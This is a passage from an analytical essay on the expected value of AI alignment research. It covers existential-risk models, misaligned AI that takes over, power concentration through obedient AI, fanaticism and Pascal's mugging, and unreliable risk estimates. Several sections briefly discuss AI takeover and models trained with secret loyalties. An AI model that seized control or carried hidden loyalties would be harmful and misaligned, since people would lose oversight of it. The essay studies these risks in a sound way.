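This comes to 4*v* if the risk is 20% a century, 9*v* if it is 10%, and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

If someone removes all of this century's risk but can't affect later centuries, the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 5*v* if the risk was 20%, and from 9*v* to 10*v* if it was 10%. The gain is *v* in both cases. In general, removing a risk of *r* adds *r* to the chance of surviving the century, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *r* × *v*/*r* = *v*.

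In Thorstad's calculation, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable, because a civilisation in constant danger has less of a future to lose. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 2% a century, but only 0.05*v* if it is 20%. People who think the risk is high usually see this as a reason to value prevention more.

Thorstad tries several ways to raise these figures. If the second century is worth twice as much as the present one, the third three times as much, and so on, then removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5*v*. If value stays constant, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century is worth about 0.56*v*, and removing nine-tenths is worth 45*v*.

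A century of life for 10 billion people is still a trillion years of life, so anyone who could remove a 10% risk of extinction should do so. But Thorstad's model undermines the claim that even a minute reduction in risk outweighs everything else. Suppose a donor removes a trillionth of a 10% risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, this is worth 100 billion lives. On Thorstad's model, it is worth one extra year of life for one person, so helping a few people out of poverty could easily do more good.

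### Whether aligned AGI would end the danger

The stakes can still be astronomical if the danger is temporary. The *time of perils* hypothesis says that existential risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period. Thorstad calculates what it would be worth to remove a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century until the period ends:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
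|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

(At one point the text gives 160*v* for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16*v*.) The value is high only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so surviving the first century gains little.

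Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a large fall in risk. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how much that would reduce the risk. If all countries acted as one, a nation with 5% of the world's people would take 20 times as many lives into account, which is far too small a change to support the argument. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model implies, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people from some disasters, but probably not from a hostile AI.

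*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the view that existential risk is high now but will later fall. It leaves out the reason for this view that matters most for alignment research, which is that an aligned AGI might end the danger. Thorstad explains in a footnote that the subject raises too many questions for one paper. One commenter on a summary by Harris found the omission very unsatisfactory, saying that AGI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another thought Thorstad was right to begin with the arguments most common in the academic literature. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Thorstad claimed only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak. If they are, the case for astronomical stakes depends on what aligned AGI would do once people had it.

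Rethink Priorities examines that case and lists 18 claims that a strong version of it may need. Some are about the present danger and some about ethics, such as whether adding more happy people makes the world better. Five are about whether AI could make humanity safe. The AI would have to be able to handle every other threat, including any hostile AI that someone built later. It would also have to keep its goals forever and never serve people who wanted to do great harm. Finally, there could be no overlooked danger that it was unable to handle.

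If all 18 claims were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the whole case would have a 0.56% chance of being true. At 50% each, the chance would be about 4 in a million. Rethink Priorities offers these figures only as illustrations, because some claims may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For example, an AI that could prevent every pandemic could probably also stop a hostile AI. The result is also very sensitive to small differences in confidence. At 95% each, the chance would be 40%.

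Multiplying all 18 is too harsh for someone who has already estimated the risk from AI. Several of the claims are about that risk, so her estimate of *q* includes them. To find out how long humanity would last after it got past AI, she needs mainly the five claims about safety. At 75% each, they give a 24% chance that aligned AGI ends the danger. If the later risk is then 0.1% a century, and stays at 10% a century otherwise, lowering AI risk by one percentage point is worth

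0.01 × (0.24 × 1,000*v* + 0.76 × 10*v*) = about 2.5*v*.

It would be worth 0.1*v* if the danger never ended and 10*v* if aligned AGI were certain to end it.

Even a small chance of lasting safety can dominate this calculation. If aligned AGI has a 1% chance of reducing the later risk to one in a million per century, a one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk is worth about 100*v*. This is why a commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains that academic critics such as Thorstad give too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. The arithmetic behind the objection is sound, but it doesn't settle whether people should base their spending on a probability of 1% or far lower.

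### If misaligned AI has value of its own

An AI that took over would still exist afterwards, along with any other AIs it built, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind. For total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible regardless of whose it is, the value of an AI takeover therefore depends on whether these AIs would enjoy their lives. If they would, *Vc* is above zero and there is less to gain from alignment.

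Some utilitarians think it quite likely that a future under misaligned AI would contain at least as much well-being as a future under human control. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness may develop in many kinds of complex mind. AIs that learn from human writing may also acquire goals fairly close to human ones. And most people are not utilitarians. They breed huge numbers of animals for meat, and would rather leave nature alone than help wild animals that suffer. A utilitarian who accepts this argument could think that alignment research has roughly no long-term value, even though it might save everyone now alive.

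One reply is that achieving goals may not require consciousness, so an AI could take over the world and settle the stars without ever feeling anything. Another is that humanity can hand over control later if AIs turn out to make better use of the universe, but probably can't take control back after losing it. Defenders of misaligned AI respond that keeping this option open is useful only if people would choose well.

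The AIs might also suffer. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a superintelligence with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to create a vast workforce, and that these workers could have moral status. Fear and stress might help them do their jobs, as they sometimes help people. If these workers did suffer, an AI takeover could be far worse than an empty universe.

Someone who is unsure might give a 50% chance that a misaligned civilisation would be worth nothing, a 25% chance that it would be as good as an aligned one, and a 25% chance that it would be as bad as an aligned one is good. Its average value is then zero, so *Vs* − *Vc* is the same as if she had ignored the issue. To lower her estimate of the stakes, she would need a reason to think that misaligned AIs are more likely to flourish than to suffer. Training on human writing is weak evidence for this, because it is better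 evidence of what AIs will understand than of what they will feel.

### If other civilisations would use the stars

Human extinction would also lose less value if other civilisations eventually used the cosmic resources that humanity left behind. According to the *existence neutrality hypothesis*, they would use most of these resources and create about as much value with them as humanity would. Its proponents estimate that other civilisations would take about 84% of the resources and use them about 90% as well. Multiplying the two gives 76%, which the proponents round to 75%. Preventing human extinction would then have only a quarter of the long-term value it seems to have.

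Making AI aligned would keep much more of its value. Suppose an aligned civilisation that spreads from Earth is worth 1, a misaligned one is worth 0, and a civilisation from Earth has a two-thirds chance of being aligned. If humanity goes extinct without leaving any AI behind, others make up 75% of the average, which is 0.5. Then:

- Preventing extinction gains 0.67 if nobody else is out there, but only 0.17 if the hypothesis is right.
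- Turning a misaligned civilisation into an aligned one gains 1 in both cases, because either one would keep other civilisations out.

A project that worked equally on preventing extinction and on preventing misaligned AI from spreading through space would lose about 30% of its value. Much alignment research is probably like this, since misaligned AI might destroy humanity and then fail to spread, or even to survive. Work on pandemics and nuclear war would lose about 75% of its long-term value. The hypothesis also implies that a misaligned AI that spreads through space is worse than extinction, because it takes resources that others would have used better.

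All of this depends on alien civilisations that nobody has detected, so the 90% is a guess. The 84% also relies on evidential decision theory, which treats a person's own choices as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will choose. Someone who thinks the hypothesis has a one in five chance of being right should reduce the long-term value of preventing extinction by about 15%, not 75%. That wouldn't change the ranking of causes much, and it wouldn't reduce the value of saving the people who would die in a pandemic.

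### Whether people would use aligned AI well

Researchers use "alignment" to mean either that an AI does what its owners want or that it acts well even when its owners don't want it to. Nearly all current work aims at the first. An AI that reliably obeys is safe from its owner's point of view, but other people also have to worry about what the owner will use it to do.

Greaves and MacAskill describe how an authoritarian leader could use superintelligence to rule the world permanently. AI police would detect rebellions, and an AI army would never join a coup against him. Before he died, he could hand power to an AI that shared his goals, which might rule for as long as civilisation lasted. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and a perfectly obedient AI would end this dependence. A small group inside a company or a democratic government could use AI in the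 same way.

Some futures with aligned AGI are bad, which lowers *Vs*. Forethought's estimates imply a 13–20% chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything if AI automates AI research by 2035 and doesn't take over. If such a future is worth nothing, alignment research is worth 13–20% less than if power were sure to be shared. If it is as bad as a future with shared power is good, alignment research is worth 26–40% less.

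Research that makes AI more obedient could also make a dictatorship more likely. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 10%, there is a 20% chance of permanent dictatorship if AI doesn't take over, and both outcomes are worth nothing. The chance of a good future is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A method that cuts the takeover risk to 9% raises this to 72.8%. But if the same method also raises the chance of dictatorship to 21%, the chance of a good future falls to 71.9%, slightly lower than without the method. Researchers can avoid some of this trade-off by working on AIs that refuse to help with a coup, or on ways to detect secret loyalties that a developer has trained into a model.

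People could also lose power without a coup or a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that human influence might shrink gradually as AI takes over more of what people do. Governments now depend on people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies depend on them as workers and managers. If AI filled these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want, even if every AI did what its owner asked. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that kept human managers out of loyalty might lose its customers to one that didn't.

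Shareholders and pensioners already live well without working, so losing jobs doesn't have to mean losing influence. But they rely on courts and governments to respect their claims. If governments stopped doing so, people who can't strike or refuse to fight would have fewer ways to respond. Aligned AI advisers might warn people early, but that would help only if people could agree on a remedy, because a single company or country that acted on the warning might fall behind the rest.

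### Dividing effort between alignment and governance

Bostrom's argument about the size of the future gives as much reason to improve that future as to make sure it happens. Beckstead (2013) pointed out in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that Bostrom's argument doesn't single out existential risk from the many other things that could affect humanity's long-term potential.

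MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter more than survival itself. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he thinks the best possible future is a narrow target that humanity could easily miss, and that people can act this century to make a better future predictably more likely.

Forethought's estimates for 2035 suggest that raising the chance that enough people with good values have power could do more good than lowering the risk of AI takeover by the same amount. MacAskill puts that chance at only 19.5%, and the overall chance of a nearly ideal future at 6.8% if AI doesn't take over. Because he multiplies several probabilities, adding a percentage point to a low one does more good than adding a point to a high one. If humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, raising the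 19.5% to 20.5% does about 4.6 times as much good as raising the 90% to 91% (0.9/0.195). Lowering the chance of extreme concentration of power by a point does about as much good as lowering takeover risk by a point.

But this assumes that a future which misses the target is worth almost nothing. Many people would think that a peaceful civilisation that lasted for millions of years was a great success, even if it could have been ten times better. If a disappointing future were worth half as much as a nearly ideal one, surviving would be worth about 0.53 on average, on a scale where the best future is worth 1. A percentage point of survival would then do slightly more good than a percentage point added to the 6.8%. With MacAskill's numbers, the two gains are equal when a disappointing future is worth about 45% of a nearly ideal one. People have very different intuitions about how much a disappointing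 future is worth, and there is no obvious way to settle the question.

People who put alignment first reply that the other problems can't be addressed without it. They argue that a misaligned AI that took over would leave no human institutions to reform, and that an aligned superintelligence could help people with everything else. The first point is correct, but governance work, like work on pandemics, loses most of its value only if the risk of takeover is very high.

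The second half depends on who controls the aligned AI. A superintelligence that did what a dictator wanted would not help anyone remove him. So limits on who can give orders to the most powerful systems, and rules about which orders they should refuse, have to be in place before those systems arrive. Other problems, such as how to share out the resources of other planets, can wait, because if humanity keeps control and no small group seizes it, people will have time, and probably better advice, to solve them.

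A donor who puts the takeover risk at around 10% therefore has no general reason to prefer alignment research to work on preventing coups, because reducing either risk by one percentage point is worth about the same. The choice depends on which risk her money would reduce more. The count from September 2025 found 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in all non-technical work, and only some of those 500 could have been working on concentration of power. If the two problems are equally tractable, the smaller field is the better choice. Trying to improve humanity's values might be worth more per percentage point, but people know much less about how to do it, and an attempt could easily spread the wrong values.

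### Counting only particular people

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On such a view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist. The trillions of possible lives in Bostrom's argument do not count as a loss, because people who are never born lose nothing.

Greaves and MacAskill think that AI risk is still enormously important on most person-affecting views. If a dictator or a misaligned AI rules over a large population for millions of years, many people or conscious AIs will have lives that could have gone better. Some person-affecting views don't allow comparisons between futures that contain different individuals, but Greaves and MacAskill find these views implausible. Their argument works best for a permanent dictatorship. For an AI that kills everyone, it works only if the AIs that follow are conscious and researchers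 today can affect how well their lives go.

Someone who counts only people now alive has to compare alignment research with other ways of saving them. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, so bed nets save about three times as many lives per dollar. In the worked example with logarithmic returns, a researcher-year that costs $1 million saves about 21,000 lives, or one for every $48, which is about 80 times as many per dollar as nets. This person's choice therefore depends on how much she thinks a researcher lowers the risk, whereas a longtermist who expects 10²⁴ future lives would choose alignment on either estimate.

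She also has more reason to want AGI soon, as Bostrom's 2026 model showed, so she should prefer alignment research that makes AGI safer without delaying it.

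## Whether uncertain and very small probabilities can set a priority

In the worked example, a year of one researcher's work saves 21,000 lives in expectation but almost certainly saves nobody, because its chance of preventing a catastrophe is 2.6 in a million. That figure comes from multiplying guesses. Some critics think nobody should stake much on so small a chance, however many lives depend on it. Others think the guesses are too unreliable to be worth multiplying.

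### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Yudkowsky described the problem with small probabilities in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can offset the low probability by threatening more people. If we judge a claim's probability by how simply it can be stated, the probability falls more slowly than the number of victims grows, because a few symbols can express a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

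*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the story into a dialogue with the philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return, which is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Philosophers call the general view behind Pascal's choice *fanaticism*. On this view, a chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize is better than a modest good for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to accept it.

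Rejecting fanaticism causes problems too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night. To avoid this, the person must at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower probability, however much larger the prize. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

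Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that opponents of fanaticism also end up with preferences they know they would reverse if they learned more. Suppose someone prefers a small sure good to a tiny chance of a vast one, cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and doesn't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. The sure good lifts the total past a given level only if everything else falls just short of that level, whereas the gamble, if it pays off, can make up a shortfall of almost any size. If her uncertainty about the past is broad enough, the gamble gives her a better chance of reaching every level, so she has to prefer it. But if she learned exactly how well life went there, she would go back to preferring the sure good, whatever she found.

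The main objection to fanaticism is that hardly anyone can believe it. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, still favours a decision theory that rejects fanaticism. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can set decision theory aside when huge values make it give bad results. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), Tarsney argues that a rational person may be fairly fanatical or fairly cautious, but that rejecting fanaticism in every case leads almost inevitably to circular preferences.

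### Whether alignment research is like the mugging

The probability of an AI catastrophe is far higher than 1 in 10 quadrillion, though one person's effect on it is tiny. Even the superforecasters, who are among the least worried, put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 1 in 260.

People often act on a very small chance of making a difference. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million citizens. Her vote is then worth $3,000 in expectation, and it would not seem fanatical for her to spend an hour voting. Now suppose a better valve lowers a nuclear reactor's annual chance of a serious accident by 1 in a million. If 400 reactors use the valve for 50 years, it has only a 2% chance of ever preventing an accident, but a regulator might well require it.

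One reason these choices seem sensible is that small effects add up, as individual votes do in an election. In the worked example, 10,000 researcher-years have a 40% chance of solving alignment and so lower the risk of catastrophe by 12 percentage points. A rule of ignoring any chance below 1 in 100,000 would have strange results. It would allow a grant for another 1,000 researcher-years, which would lower the risk by about 0.25 percentage points. But it would dismiss the contribution of each person who did a year of that work, because one year lowers the risk by only about 1 in 400,000 on average.

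Wilkinson makes a similar point about moral decisions in general. How well the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, so taking long shots can be a good policy for all of them even if most achieve nothing. This argument is strongest when the long shots succeed or fail independently. There are many elections and many reactors, but AGI may arrive only once, and if alignment is impossible, all alignment researchers will fail.

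The comparison with voting and engineering also fails because the probabilities rest on very different evidence. Statisticians can estimate the chance of a tied election from past results, and engineers can test a valve, but the figure of 2.6 in a million comes from a guess about how hard an unsolved problem is. A voter also knows which candidate her vote helps, whereas a researcher can't be sure that her work makes AGI safer.

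Even some opponents of fanaticism might have to accept long shots with odds of a few in a million. Wilkinson cites an argument by Tarsney that people are extremely uncertain about how much value the universe contains, partly because they don't know how many planets have life. Such broad uncertainty can favour the long shot, as in the Indus Valley case. Tarsney thinks it often does so for chances down to about 1 in a billion, and probably lower.

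Some arguments for alignment come closer to Pascal's mugging. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 donation lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, that does less good than spending $100 on bed nets, so the donation looks better only because of the 10²⁴ lives that might come later. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks a stranger to buy him a pint, and the case for buying it rests on the minute chance that an everyday act affects humanity's whole future. Someone who would refuse to buy the pint should be wary of the $100 argument too. The worked example is less vulnerable to this objection because the benefit to people now alive is enough to justify the cost of a researcher-year.

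### Probabilities that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probability estimates themselves in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroids. Neither exists for extinction from AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which other people might trust if the forecaster has a good record.

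But a good record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would have the better score.

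Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from broader differences in worldview, not just views about AI, which may be why months of argument didn't resolve them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high overall, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

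Their conclusion is about governments, which have to justify costly restrictions to the people who bear the costs. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. So their objection is serious for Jones's share of GDP, but less so for a donor, who doesn't have to justify a gift to anyone.

An unreliable estimate can also be too low. One commenter asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so unsure about the risk and still claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Another pointed out that astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything about them, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems controllable in order to sell them. This second problem matters more for marginal value, because without a baseline it is hard to say how much of the risk additional research removes.

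In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect AI to transform society much as electricity did, over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. People could then control it by familiar means, such as audits, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access. If they are right, there will be no single moment of arrival, and money would do more good if spent on making society resilient to accidents and misuse than on trying to perfect the alignment of one system beforehand. Slow adoption is more plausible in hospitals and courts than in AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it.

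### What happens when people multiply guesses

Many estimates of AI risk multiply several probabilities, as Carlsmith's does. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four things to happen, and that for each of them we think the probability is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. If our uncertainties about the four are independent, the possible results are:

| Number of probabilities that are 50% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe | Share of the average risk |
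|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 6.25% | 68% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 0.625% | 27% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.0625% | 4% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.00625% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.000625% | under 0.01% |

The risk estimate multiplies four independent probabilities, each treated as equally likely to be 5% or 50%, so the highest possible result is 10,000 times the lowest. The average risk is 0.57%, about nine times the median. More than two-thirds of that average comes from the case where all four probabilities are 50%, which has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Lowering the optimistic figure from 5% to 0.5% for all four would reduce the average by less than a third, while raising the pessimistic figure from 50% to 70% would more than triple it.

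Averaging can still be reasonable. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 16 chance that the risk is 6.25% should take that possibility seriously, for the same reason people insure their houses. But the 1 in 16 is also a guess. If the four probabilities were always high or low together, the pessimistic case would have a 50% chance and the average risk would be 3.1%.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used this kind of analysis to argue that averages are misleading. The essay's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and the risk is probably below 3%, according to its analysis. Commenters disputed its use of geometric means. For example, the geometric mean of 10% and 0.1% is 1%, while the ordinary mean is about 5%. Bates replied that there were sound reasons for using the geometric mean but that the ordinary one was also reasonable. The ordinary mean is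 correct for a funder who thinks each of these two figures has an even chance of being right, because the risk really is 10% in half of the cases she is considering.

### When research might do harm

In the worked example, we assumed that alignment research lowers the risk. But every action also has effects that nobody can foresee, which creates a difficulty that philosophers call *cluelessness*. A driver who stops for a pedestrian delays other people, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. We have no more reason to expect these effects to be good than bad, so they cancel out in expectation.

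*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a similar answer to Pascal's problem, called "many muggers". If one improbable being might reward Pascal for handing over his wallet, others might reward him for keeping it.

Greaves has pointed out that cases are harder when we have good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Alignment research is one of these cases, because it may make AGI safer but may also make it arrive sooner or be more useful to a dictator.

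Suppose a researcher-year either lowers the risk by 2.6 in a million or raises it by the same amount. With a 60% chance of helping, it lowers the expected risk by about 0.5 in a million, but with a 45% chance, it raises the expected risk by about 0.3 in a million. A donor who can't tell which estimate is more accurate doesn't know whether to fund the research or pay to stop it.

Other causes have the same problem. Saving children with bed nets changes population, economic growth and meat consumption for centuries, in ways nobody can trace. But nets also have a large benefit that is measurable within a few years. A donor who sets aside everything she can't predict still has a reason to buy nets, and much less reason to fund alignment. Within alignment, she should be most doubtful about methods that also make AI more profitable, and less doubtful about work such as detecting secret loyalties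 in a model.

### What a cautious funder could do

A funder who distrusts her estimates could divide her money between different views about what matters. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended this approach in 2016 and called it *worldview diversification*. With $100 million, she might set aside $40 million for whatever is best if future generations matter as much as the present one, and $60 million for whatever does most for people and animals alive today. Alignment would compete with biosecurity for the $40 million, and that amount would not grow however large she estimated the future to be. The 40:60 split is a judgement call. Small donors have less reason to divide their money, because $1,000 hardly affects what the next $1,000 can achieve, and other donors already support the other views.

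Karnofsky had argued in 2011 that people should discount fragile estimates by treating them as imprecise measurements and combining them with what they know about similar projects. Suppose good charities typically do about as much good per dollar as bed nets, give or take a factor of 3. The worked example implies that alignment research does 80 times as much good as nets, but such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 30. Another health charity is estimated to do 3 times as much good as nets, and that estimate is much better tested and typically accurate to within about 25%.

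If all these errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the central estimate for alignment falls from 80 times to about 1.5 times, while the one for the health charity stays close to 3. Optimistic possibilities pull the average for alignment up to 2.6 times, which is still slightly below the health charity's average of 2.9 times. If good charities typically differ by a factor of 10 instead of 3, the central estimate for alignment is about 4 times, and alignment ranks above the health charity. So the result depends on how exceptional the funder thinks a charity can be. This approach also gives her a reason to pay for experiments that would make the estimate less uncertain, such as tests of whether a method still works on much larger models.

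She could also prefer work that is useful under many assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense for a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter who asked about uncertainty added that these policies should also do good if the risk is high. In alignment research, this would favour making current systems more reliable and harder to misuse.

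The drawback is that companies already pay for much of that work. In the earlier example of two problems, the commercial one had received nine times as much work as the neglected one. Suppose the neglected problem might not exist, and that if it doesn't, solving the commercial one would be enough. One more researcher-year then does more good on the neglected problem if the chance that it exists is above about 23%. A funder can therefore think the neglected problem probably doesn't exist and still do the most good by funding work on it.

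### Whether the priority draws attention from present harms

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but think talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that described "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk as unconstructive and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

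*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later versions of the survey also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

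The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for many tests. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce this result, and people in all of its groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

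This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But Hoes and Gilardi measured survey answers, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so a parliament could neglect present harms even if voters remained worried about them.

Alignment research can also draw money and talent away from work on present AI harms without any change in public opinion. A machine-learning researcher who spends a year on deception in future systems can't spend the same year on biased hiring software. How much is lost depends on what people would otherwise have done. A donor who chooses alignment over pandemic prevention takes nothing from work on present harms such as deepfakes, but a university that replaces a post in algorithmic fairness with one in alignment does.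 Some research helps with both, since a method that reveals why a model rejected a loan application might also help detect deception in future systems.
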